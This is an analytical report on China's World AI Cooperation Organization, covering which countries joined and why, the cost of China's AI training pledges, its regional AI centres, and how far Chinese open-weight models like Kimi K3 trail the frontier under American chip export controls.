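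Kazakhstan has some protection against an ultimatum. The Times of Central Asia notes that the country mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025, and that 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators came from there. The United States wants nuclear power for its data centres and has few other uranium suppliers of that size. A poorer signatory with nothing comparable to sell, such as Togo or Lesotho, would find it much harder to refuse an ultimatum.

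### Malaysia and what following looks like

The United States was putting pressure on Malaysia over AI well before Malaysia signed the WAICO Agreement. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would deploy AI servers built on chips from the Chinese company Huawei in a national project. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, after they drew attention in Washington. That July, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for any export or transit of high-performance American AI chips. The United States had been pressing Malaysia to stop such chips from reaching China.

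Malaysia acted as a follower of the United States when it introduced the permit rule. It changed its regulations on a subject that mattered to the stronger state, even though this did some harm to its own traders and to its relations with China. The United States achieved this without a treaty or a new organisation. It controlled the supply of chips that Malaysia's data centres depend on, and it was considering tighter export rules for Malaysia at the time.

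China has gained nothing comparable from Malaysia's membership in WAICO. That is only weak evidence against China, because the organisation has barely begun and has not asked its members to change any rules. China also may not want anything so specific. If its aim is to sell AI services and have friendly governments take part when states discuss standards, Malaysia's signature already serves part of that aim. But the signature is too weak to support Chinese officials' claim that the world is answering China's call.

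### Followers and hedgers

Hedging means keeping useful ties with rival powers so that neither can easily cut a country off or dictate to it. A hedging state and a follower may both sign the same treaty, but when the leader asks for a major sacrifice, the follower makes it while the hedging state looks for a way to avoid choosing sides.

Several other WAICO signatories have also joined arrangements that the United States or its allies lead:

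- Kenya was a founding member of the American-convened network of AI safety institutes.
- Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights on the day it opened.
- Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada first proposed and the OECD now hosts.
- Indonesia and Brazil are candidates to join the OECD itself.

None of these bodies requires exclusive loyalty, so a country can join both them and WAICO without contradiction. A country with few AI specialists can reasonably use one network's testing method and send people to train with another. This overlap in membership makes it hard to describe WAICO's signatories as a Chinese bloc.

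Some members had little reason to hedge between China and the United States. Russia, Iran and Cuba were already under heavy American sanctions and had few Western alternatives, so signing did almost no further harm to their relations with Washington. China can rely on their support, but it could have done so without WAICO. Laos and Cambodia depend on China for much of their investment and are probably the most likely to adopt Chinese rules if WAICO recommends them. Even in their case, only a changed law or purchasing decision would show that they were following China on AI governance and not just depending on it as before.

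The most informative members are therefore those with real alternatives, such as Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa. So far they seem to be hedging. If the State Department did send its letter and Kazakhstan gave up Pax Silica to stay in WAICO, that would be the first good evidence that the organisation could keep a member despite American pressure. If Kazakhstan left WAICO instead, other signatories would probably hesitate to ratify.

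An American demand that countries choose one side could also help China. Many of these governments joined both sides because they did not want either power to control their choices, and such a demand would confirm their fear. Basu argued in May 2026 that developing countries should not have to choose between Chinese diplomatic expansion and what he called the Trump administration's "unpredictable mercantilism". Beijing would look better than Washington even without being generous, as long as it did not make the same demand.

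### António Guterres in Shanghai

China's most valuable guest at the signing ceremony was UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The next day he told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of the initiative Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

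These words helped China with governments that wanted Chinese training or technology but worried about undermining the United Nations. Guterres had spent years building the UN's own scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and the Dialogue had met in Geneva the week before. If he saw no conflict between the new organization and the UN's work, a foreign minister in Tanzania or Brazil could more easily tell a sceptical parliament that there was none. Eight more states signed within two weeks of his speech, though several were probably already preparing to sign.

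Guterres's endorsement has limits. As Secretary-General, he cannot commit the UN's members, and the General Assembly has not adopted WAICO as a partner or given it any task. When he referred to Xi's initiative, he was describing the organisation's undisputed origin, not predicting its success. His remark about a seat for every nation fits the UN better than WAICO, which can reject applicants. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor may be warier of attending events that one great power has organised in competition with another.

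Governments that had stayed out for fear of American displeasure or Chinese influence gained no new reason to join from his presence, and no G7 or EU government is known to have signed since.

### Whom the public trusts

In democracies, public distrust can make it harder for governments to ratify treaties or adopt another country's rules. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China.

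The survey result is bad for China, but it reflects opinion in countries that stayed out of WAICO more than in its members. Only four of the 25 countries surveyed, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, later signed the WAICO Agreement. Nine belong to the European Union, which probably helped the EU's score. The median also gives a small rich country the same weight as a large poor one. The survey came before WAICO, the Action Plan and the American order to leave 66 international bodies, and opinion of China and the United States may have changed since.

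The European Union's lead over China and the United States in public trust is large enough to matter. The EU has regulated its own market with an AI law, while China and the United States have mostly offered other countries their products. Public trust cannot make up for the EU's shortage of material capacity, but it suggests that many people would prefer that neither the United States nor China lead AI governance.

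### How much of Basu's judgement survives

On 21 May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not supported the new institutions that China wanted to create. He was right at the time. Before the signing ceremony, no country had formally announced that it would join WAICO, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight weeks after Basu wrote, 28 governments, most of them from developing countries, signed the treaty with China. His statement is no longer true of those developing countries, and China deserves credit for quickly turning a vague proposal into a treaty that Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa were willing to sign.

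However, most developing countries have not signed. The Group of 77 and China, the bloc that represents them at the United Nations, has more than 130 members, and fewer than a quarter are in WAICO. Nigeria, Egypt, Bangladesh and Mexico were not among the first 37. Some may be slow because joining a new organisation takes legal work and WAICO had existed on paper for only a few months. Others may be waiting to see what it provides, or what the United States does to those who join.

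Basu's broader argument has held up better. He expected developing countries to use Chinese technology selectively and to work with China, Europe and the United States at once, without fully adopting China's state-centred view of AI. He based this partly on the past decade of cyber diplomacy, in which China and Russia had won some support for their positions but not broad acceptance. The signatories' behaviour fits that forecast. The Agreement let them support Chinese leadership of an organisation without giving up their other partners or rewriting their laws. By mid-November, only China and Russia were known to have gone beyond signing and accepted it as binding.

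## Training places and cooperation centres: what China pays for

On 17 July 2026, the day after the first 29 states signed WAICO's Agreement, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference what China would provide to developing countries over the next five years. His pledges are directly relevant to the test of willingness to bear costs, and unlike most of the Action Plan, they include numbers that outsiders can check later.

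### The three pledges

Xi Jinping promised 5,000 "opportunities in AI training and seminar programs" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also promised AI application centres with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, and said China would enable 30 countries to use the Mazu weather-warning system. He gave no budget for any of this and did not say how long a course would last. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the training as running through the cooperation centres, but Xi listed the two separately.

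Mazu probably does the most obvious good. Dockworkers at the port of Doraleh in Djibouti now get text messages about dangerous weather 24 hours ahead, according to China News Service's *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (2026). Djibouti was not among the first 37 signatories of WAICO, so China evidently does not reserve the system for members. But it is hard to tell how much the pledge adds. If China counts only the seven countries that already ran Mazu, it needs 23 more to reach its target of 30. If it also counts the more than 40 with cloud-based applications, it had already met the target when Xi announced it.

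China was already running this kind of training. The foreign ministry says its second AI capacity-building workshop, at Tsinghua University in May 2025, drew participants from nearly 40 countries and regional organisations. Officials and experts from 20 countries attended the third that October, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). By late 2025, the region of Guangxi, which borders Vietnam, had held seven AI courses for 260 people from Vietnam, Laos and Myanmar, according to Seetao's *Nanning announces AI cooperation between Guangxi and 8 ASEAN countries* (2025).

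### How many places, and at what price

Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years, or 1,000 a year, to developing countries in general. If the places were spread across the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, each country would get seven or eight a year. If they all went to the 37 other WAICO signatories, each would get about 27 a year, enough to train a fair part of a small country's digital ministry.

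This is a small programme by the standards of Chinese aid. *Chinese Agricultural Training Courses for African Officials* (Tugendhat and Alemu, 2016) estimates that around 10,000 African officials trained in China each year, across all subjects. One academy under the commerce ministry, AIBO, has taught nearly 70,000 people from developing countries since 1998.

Some of the 5,000 places may not be new. The science ministry already runs short technical courses for developing countries, and its 2025 funding guide, *2025年度发展中国家技术培训班项目申报指南* (2025), provided for 21 courses on AI. At the usual 20 people per course, that is 420 places a year, or 2,100 over five years. The guide tells host institutions to focus on fulfilling Chinese leaders' diplomatic commitments, so Beijing could easily count these courses towards Xi's total. The 2026 guide, *2026年度发展中国家技术培训班项目申报指南*, raised the number of courses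 on all subjects from 90 to at least 100 and again put AI first.

The same programme offers the best basis for estimating the cost. China's Ministry of Science and Technology set aside 4.2 million yuan for the 21 AI courses, or 200,000 yuan each. A standard course has 20 people and lasts 15 or 20 days, according to the ministry's *科技部国际合作司关于组织申报2018年度发展中国家技术培训班项目的通知* (2017). So each place costs the ministry about 10,000 yuan, or $1,475 at the exchange rate KrASIA used in July 2026.

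The full cost could be higher, because it is unclear whether the grant includes airfares. Finance ministry rules from 2008 list international travel separately from teaching. China normally pays for this travel. A notice on the website of the Indonesian polytechnic Polman Bandung lists flights, lodging, insurance and a small daily allowance among the expenses the Chinese government covers. The university or institute that hosts a course may also add its own money. The table shows how much these possibilities change the total.

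| Assumption | Cost per place | 5,000 places | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant covers everything | 10,000 yuan ($1,475) | $7.4 million | $1.5 million |
| Airfares cost another 10,000 yuan | 20,000 yuan ($2,950) | $14.8 million | $3.0 million |
| Airfares are extra, and teaching and lodging cost three times the grant | 40,000 yuan ($5,900) | $29.5 million | $5.9 million |

The airfare and the tripling are guesses, and the total would be lower if many of the "opportunities" were two-day seminars. But the pledge would burden a government of China's size only if it cost far more than the figure in the last row. The centres and Mazu will add to the cost, but neither has a published budget on which to base an estimate.

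### Two weeks in Shanghai

One example of the training is a course that China's science ministry hosted from 11 to 25 April 2026. The China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the country's internet domain names, organised it. CGAIG (2026), the Fudan University centre whose secretary-general gave one of the lectures, reports that 21 people from 12 developing countries attended. The countries included Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Kenya, which later signed the WAICO Agreement, and Gambia and Rwanda, which were not among its first 37 signatories.

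Eighteen lecturers taught the participants. The largest group covered industrial uses of AI, in areas such as steel production, seismic exploration and hospitals. Five lecturers came from companies: the phone maker OPPO, TikTok's owner ByteDance, the model developer MiniMax, the telecoms supplier FiberHome and Midu Technology. The participants also visited Ant Group, a payments company, and ZKH, which sells industrial supplies.

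Only two lectures came under the heading of safety and governance. One covered how governments can use AI in their own work, and the other, by Midu's international business director, covered managing information in the AI era. Elsewhere in the programme, an associate dean of Fudan's School of Marxism discussed recent advances in AI and their relationship with China's model of governance. Officials probably did not learn how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but they could see how a steelworks uses cameras and sensors.

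CGAIG does not mention any equipment given to the participants, so there may have been none, but the companies gained introductions to them. China Daily's *AI experts from 10 countries attend industrial AI training in Shanghai* (2026) describes a similar 15-day course in June. Its programme included SenseTime, which is known for facial recognition, and a centre for MindSpore, Huawei's software for building AI models. Engineers who learn on MindSpore will find it easier to work with Huawei's chips than engineers who learned on an American system. People from Hungary, Romania and the Philippines attended that course, so it was not limited to countries that had signed the WAICO Agreement.

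There seems to be no public evaluation of what participants in these courses learned or whether they used it. Several participants in the April course said they saw it as a starting point for work at home and wanted joint research with Chinese institutions.

Researchers can evaluate such courses. Tugendhat and Alemu studied the Chinese agricultural courses by attending them, examining the curricula and interviewing lecturers and participants in China, Ethiopia, Ghana and Zimbabwe. A similar study of AI courses could also test the claim by ARTICLE 19's Michael Caster that training makes China's approach seem normal to foreign officials, by comparing the rules that former participants draft with those drafted by colleagues who did not attend. Until somebody does this, the number of people trained is some evidence of China's effort but not of its influence.

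### The centres already open

At least two of the six groupings on Xi's list, ASEAN and BRICS, had Chinese AI centres before he spoke. ASEAN had two, backed by different Chinese ministries.

The older of the ASEAN centres is in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi. China's main economic planning agency said at the launch that it would build AI infrastructure, offer open-source platforms and train people, according to Xinhua's *China-ASEAN AI application center construction officially launched* (2025). A year later, Xinhua's *From crop planting to dental health* (2026) reported that the centre had catalogued more than 1,000 possible uses of AI and opened 279 of them to developers. It had offices in Vietnam, Laos and Malaysia and had backed more than 30 cross-border projects.

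One product on show there is Landy AI, a farming model from a Guangxi company called JJR. A farmer marks a plot on a map and enters a crop, and the model returns a report on whether the crop suits the land and what it might earn. It works in six languages, including Lao, Thai and Khmer. JJR expects its systems to cut labour costs by more than 20 per cent. A Guangxi hospital has built a platform that helps patients practise their speech after cleft lip and palate surgery. It has handled more than 2,000 patient visits, some of them in Laos, where patients might otherwise have to travel far for therapy.

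Neither Xinhua nor the trade site Seetao identifies the companies whose chips and servers the Nanning centre uses. One clue is that the founders of its 55-member business alliance include Moore Threads, which designs graphics chips, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. According to Seetao's *China ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Center established in Guangxi* (2026), the alliance is meant to solve problems that Chinese companies face in ASEAN markets, such as intellectual property barriers and unfamiliar regulations, and its tasks include "international market promotion".

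The other ASEAN centre opened in Beijing on 24 May 2026 under the industry ministry. SESEC's *New China-ASEAN AI Cooperation Mechanism Launched in Beijing* (2026) lists its four priorities as research, trade and investment, common standards, and capacity-building. ASEAN's Secretary-General asked for much the same in *Opening Remarks* (Kao, 2026), calling on both sides to "move beyond the issue of AI governance principles" and concentrate on deployment. He also wanted training for ASEAN officials and cheap language models suited to the region. On safety, he offered the help of ASEAN's planned AI safety network in testing whether models comply with regulations. But China can hardly be blamed for neglecting frontier risk in the centre when ASEAN, its main foreign partner there, asked for a focus on deployment.

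Laos signed an agreement with Guangxi for its own centre in February 2025, and Lingua Sinica's *China and Laos Build AI Innovation Cooperation Center* (2025) describes it as China's first AI platform with an ASEAN country. By December, Guangxi and Laos had released a Lao national AI model, which Seetao calls the country's first. Large developers have little commercial reason to build a model for a language with so few speakers, so Chinese help may have produced something the market would not have. Basu, however, warns that a model from a Chinese company might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest, wherever people use it.

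The BRICS centre in Shanghai is the most openly commercial. Its first publication was a framework to guide AI companies' expansion abroad, according to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). The centre also introduced an AI agent called Navigator, which advises companies on entering foreign markets, and a database of AI policies, trade-zone rules and taxes in more than 30 countries and regions. Companies from any BRICS country may use these tools, but China has far more AI companies ready to expand than most other members.

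### Gifts and sales

One test of whether a project is a gift or export promotion is whether a company would have paid for it in the hope of winning orders. A company probably wouldn't pay for storm warnings in Djibouti or speech therapy in rural Laos, so these are mostly gifts. The BRICS centre's market database and much of the Nanning centre's work are export promotion, which most trading nations provide for their companies.

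Training falls between the two. Participants pay little or nothing, and they can use what they learn with any supplier. But one purpose of the science ministry's courses, according to its 2017 notice, is to help major Chinese technology companies "go out" into foreign markets. Some training is closer to recruitment. Xinhua's *AI expands space for China-ASEAN education cooperation* (2026) describes 20 Vietnamese students who took a four-month course in Chinese and AI at Shandong University, then joined the Vietnamese branch of Goertek, the Chinese manufacturer that had helped to set up the course. Goertek had good reason to pay for the training because it gained trained staff.

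The BRICS innovation centre in Xiamen (BPIC), which is separate from the Shanghai centre, runs a training programme that is small compared with its industrial projects. Its scholarship covers training costs, and its *Invitation for Applications* (2026) offered visits to Alibaba and the robot maker Unitree, along with an event for matching industrial projects with partners. Twenty-five people took part. Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Key platforms in place to boost industrial ties among BRICS members*, report that the centre has finalised 138 projects over five years, with a total investment of more than 62 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion).

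Defenders of China could rightly reply that earlier leaders also profited from what they supplied. European governments spent much of their Marshall Plan aid on American goods, and the open internet that Washington promoted suited American firms. The theory also allows a leader to profit. The large state in the earlier example gained overall and still led, because the small states benefited without having to buy anything from it.

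So it would be unfair to require China to make a loss. It is better to ask how much a country gets if it never becomes a customer. It gets a lot from Mazu, something useful from a training place and very little from the Nanning alliance. The Marshall Plan also cost the United States about $13 billion, mostly in grants, which was nearly 5 per cent of a year's national output at the time. China does not need to spend on that scale to teach people about AI. But American taxpayers plainly bore a cost, whatever American exporters earned, and it is hard to say the same of Chinese taxpayers when a programme may cost $1.5 million a year.

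### What other governments spend

Jiang (2026) argues in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* that the United States and Europe rarely mention capacity-building or technology assistance when they discuss AI governance. That claim was exaggerated even before 2025. In November 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation were among the backers of an £80 million programme on AI for development, starting in Africa. In September 2024 the State Department and eight American technology companies promised more than $100 million for AI in developing countries. Part of this was access to the companies' own models and computing power, so the offer mixed gifts with sales, much as China's does.

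Both sums are several times the likely cost of Xi's training places, but they cover different things, and they were only promises. The Trump administration has since closed the American aid agency, USAID, and it is unclear how much of the American share was ever paid out. The State Department's offer of money after the Pax Silica summit is for supply chains. The European Union funds digital projects abroad mainly through Global Gateway, its infrastructure programme, where spending on AI training is hard to separate from spending on cables and networks. At the United Nations, António Guterres called in February 2026 for a global AI fund with a target, rather than a budget, of $3 billion.

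Chinese spending can't be reliably compared with American, European or UN spending, because China publishes no total and there is no reliable current total for the others. Beijing has made a new offer with specific numbers, while Washington has turned to selling export packages. For a ministry choosing between a free course in Shanghai and buying an American package, the lack of a free American alternative may matter more than the size of the Chinese offer. China's largest contribution may be the weights that its companies give away for many of their models, which don't appear in any aid budget.

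### The World Health Organization's bill

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States, the largest contributor to the World Health Organization (WHO), to leave the organisation. At a WHO board meeting soon afterwards, China opposed a 20 per cent rise in members' assessed contributions. Members had agreed to the rise in principle in 2022, to make the WHO less dependent on donors, but had yet to decide on it. Only one other state opposed it, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. China's delegate cited the "sluggish" global recovery. Ethiopia supported the increase, as did Senegal on behalf of the WHO's 47 African members, many of them far poorer than China.

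China's dues were about to rise from $87.6 million in 2025 to $137.8 million in 2026. The 20 per cent general rise accounted for less than half of the increase. The rest came from a new UN scale, which raised China's share from 15 to 20 per cent because its economy had grown. Without the general rise, China would have owed about $115 million, so it was resisting an extra $23 million a year. That is about fifteen times the lowest estimate for the training places and almost four times the highest.

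In May 2025 the World Health Assembly approved the rise in dues anyway, and Vice Premier Liu Guozhong told the assembly that China would give the WHO $500 million over five years. This was a large sum when the WHO badly needed money, but if it includes the growth in China's dues, China would have owed about half of it anyway. Still, China stayed in the WHO and paid despite its reluctance, while the United States left.

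The two decisions are consistent if Beijing cares about control as well as cost. Assessed contributions go into a common budget that the members decide together how to spend. A donor can announce a voluntary gift, and can usually choose what it is for and when to stop giving. The training places are voluntary gifts, and Chinese ministries select the hosts, the lecturers and the companies on the itinerary. WAICO's dues will follow the postal union's scale, but China could pay for some of the 5,000 places through WAICO's common budget and let the other members decide who teaches and what they teach.

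## Chinese open-weight models: their reach, the chip shortage and the draft export controls

Chinese companies give away many of their AI models, which reach far more people than Beijing's training courses do. The models are also the best evidence that China has the material capacity to support its rules. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would get little attention without them. The strongest models come from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day 29 governments signed the WAICO Agreement, and K3.1 Pro in October.

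### What Kimi can do, and at what price

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in tests by Arena, a company that ranks models by asking people to compare their answers. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 per cent less.

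K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, but it beat the newer Fable 5 on only 12, according to the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

A model can evidently match the frontier on web pages but be well behind on harder work such as hacking, where the British and American government bodies that test frontier AI found a larger gap. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. In another test, with 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20 cases.

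K3.1 Pro uses the same underlying network as K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement over K3 to much more computing power for the last stage of training, in which the model practised tasks from hundreds of fields and learned from its scores. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index that combines ten tests, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of the best OpenAI and Google models listed, both at 53. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

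The new model is not especially cheap. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, which is half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind the index, reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model used 150 million tokens on the full set of tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, so the saving per task is smaller than the token prices suggest.

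China's very cheap models are less capable. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, compares K3.1 Pro with the lighter "Flash" models that DeepSeek and MiniMax released the same month. A customer who sent and received a million tokens would pay Moonshot $12, and either of the others 75 cents outside peak hours. A ministry usually has to choose between an excellent model and a nearly free one, although Chinese officials like to advertise models that are both.

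### How many months behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the day a developer published the weights of a model that matched it. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but 52 days behind when the company began selling access to it twelve days earlier.

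The gap then grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By 3 December it had reached 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China is therefore about three months ahead of the United States in open-weight models, though it trails by about three months when all models are counted.

Several other estimates of the gap are larger:

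- CAISI (2026), the American testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April.
- Epoch AI (2026) found an average gap of four months between the best open and closed models since January.
- On hacking alone, Epoch's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave the top position among open models to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and so raise its score. Overall, the best Chinese models appear to be three to eight months behind, and nearer to eight on the tasks that worry security agencies.

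The gap with American companies' unreleased models is probably wider, because, as Raschka points out, those models may have reached the same scores earlier. There is also a dispute about how Moonshot got so close. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused it of "distilling" Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their answers. If he is right, Kimi's scores partly reflect American capacity. A company that learns this way can stay close behind a rival but will find it hard to pass one, and the rival can try to cut off its access.

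Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that either kind is good enough for work a person could finish in under eight hours. The delay matters little to a government that wants to translate forms or summarise court files, but it matters more for frontier risk. New dangerous abilities will usually appear in American models first, so American companies and testers will know about them before Chinese regulators do. That head start will make it hard for China to lead the world's response.

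### Downloads and users

Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly one billion downloads, according to a South China Morning Post figure cited by Chatham House. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, with about 17 per cent of downloads to about 16 per cent over roughly the year to August 2025. Most of this demand goes to a few developers, and Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes adoption as "brutally concentrated".

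Download totals are a poor measure of how many people use a model, and a billion downloads could come from fewer than a million users. A server that fetches a fresh copy each time it restarts can add hundreds of downloads in a month, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves ten million customers adds one. The totals also leave out people who use a Chinese model through an app or a cloud company. They don't show whether anyone relies on the model for something important, since a student's experiment counts as much as a health ministry's hospital system.

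Sales are better evidence, because customers pay only for products they want. Moonshot's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, had passed $1 billion by August 2026, up from $300 million in June. 虎嗅网, which takes these figures from Bloomberg, adds that the company earns more abroad than in China. This shows real demand, but not how much of it comes from the developing countries that Beijing is courting rather than from, say, programmers in California.

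Many poorer countries could not run Kimi themselves anyway. At one byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. Storing them would fill about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and serving users would require more memory. A small ministry will therefore either run one of the smaller Qwen models or rent access to Kimi from a data-centre operator. Renting would leave it nearly as dependent on a supplier as using a closed model would.

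The licence terms also vary. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, that DeepSeek and Qwen use standard licences that let anyone alter or sell the model. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once they pass $20 million in revenue. None of these developers publishes the training data and code needed to rebuild its models, so the models are open-weight but not strictly open source.

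### The chip shortage

China's weakest point is compute. In Epoch AI's 2025 count of AI supercomputers, the United States had about five times China's capacity. The count sorts machines by location, so China's total excludes an important source of computing power, the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Engineers at the 2026 Shanghai conference said that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the best international ones (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). One called them "less than H100", referring to an Nvidia chip from 2022. Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they access through partners outside China.

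Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking many of them. Its Atlas 950 system, which it showed at the conference, links 8,192. This works reasonably well for training, which is one enormous job, but does much less to reduce the cost of answering each customer's question. Because of the shortage, Chinese developers' engineers also spend time rewriting software to run on Huawei's hardware.

Washington has loosened some chip controls and tightened others. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the American government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider licences case by case instead of normally refusing them. The H200 is still better than anything Huawei makes, though Graylin and colleagues mention projections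 in Congress that China will match it in 2028. But Washington still decides on each sale, and Beijing has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips because it wants them to support Chinese suppliers.

On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips if a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Before the rule, a Chinese developer could train a model on Nvidia chips in another country without importing any. The rule also affects other countries. The owners of Malaysia's data centres, for example, may now have to choose between Chinese customers and American chips.

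Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot has some reason to exaggerate or play down the damage when it talks to investors or officials, but the forecast fits what the engineers said in Shanghai about where Chinese developers train their models.

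Suppose each new Moonshot model starts three months behind the frontier and no other Chinese company does better. If the next model comes six months later, the gap grows to nine months before it narrows again, and if it takes a year, the gap grows to fifteen. In practice, models from other Chinese companies would narrow the gap somewhat, as would improved versions of existing models, as K3.1 Pro did. Even so, a longer wait between models would make it much harder for China to present its models as equal to the best.

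It is disputed whether the controls work overall. Supporters say the two-generation gap is what they wanted. Critics say Chinese companies have responded by learning to train abroad, link weaker chips and write more efficient software, and will keep these skills even if the controls end. Graylin sees merit in both arguments. He thinks the controls measurably hinder work at the frontier, but that tightening them further would now achieve less. He wrote this before the November rule, which targets the most important of those workarounds.

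The chip shortage matters for governance because it limits what China can offer other states. China can give them excellent models for free, but it has too few good chips for its own developers and is unlikely to have many to spare for countries such as Senegal or Laos. The United States can offer a friendly government a data centre full of the best chips. None of the pledges Xi Jinping made in July 2026 specified an amount of computing power.

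### Whether rules travel with a model

Veronika Blablová thinks Chinese norms are more likely to spread through products than through documents. In the CEIAS collection, she points to the low cost and permissive licences of Chinese models. She does not set out each step, but a hypothetical example shows how this could work. Suppose Kenya's health ministry builds an advice service for patients on Qwen. Its contractors learn Alibaba's tools and check the service with Chinese tests, because these come with clear instructions. Two years later, Kenya's regulator needs a safety standard for medical chatbots. The easiest to adopt is the one the country's largest chatbot already meets, and any foreign competitor then has to meet it too.

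Some Chinese rules also shape the model from the start. Chinese law requires AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", so developers filter training data and adjust answers. A Kenyan user might notice this when asking a general assistant about Taiwan, but not when asking the health service about vaccines.

The mechanism is easy to defeat because whoever holds the weights can change them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on about 300 subjects that the Chinese state censors, and published the result. DeepSeek's licence allowed this, and the company had no way to stop it. Developers can write conditions into their licences. Z.ai, for example, requires companies with more than $10 billion in revenue to go through a security review before using GLM-5.3. But Lambert notes that courts have hardly tested such conditions,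 and the Chinese government would have even less chance of enforcing its own policies this way.

Users can also switch suppliers easily. Willison tried K3.1 Pro with a general-purpose command that works with any service compatible with OpenAI's interface, the set of instructions through which a program sends requests to a model. To switch, he would have had to change little more than an address, a password and the model's name. OpenAI, an American company, designed the interface, which has become a standard by spreading through products. Moonshot adopted it because customers already used it.

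Chinese influence is more likely to last where the model comes with things that are hard to replace, such as a Huawei data centre, a maintenance contract and staff trained on Chinese software. China's hold then comes from the hardware and the contract, and would be much the same with almost any other model. American chips likewise give Washington more leverage than free weights give Beijing, because Nvidia's customers need further deliveries, while someone who has downloaded Qwen needs nothing more from Alibaba until a better version appears.

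Yet the same weakness makes open weights the part of China's offer that most resembles a public good. Once a developer publishes a model under a permissive licence, people can use it regardless of their country's relations with Beijing. Kindleberger would probably have recognised such a model as something a leader provides, even though it wins few followers in the strict sense.

### Censorship and data security

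The privacy risk of using a Chinese AI model depends on where the model runs. DeepSeek's app sends users' text to the company's servers, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had passed prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without users' consent. A ministry that runs downloaded weights on its own servers avoids this risk because it doesn't have to send the text to DeepSeek.

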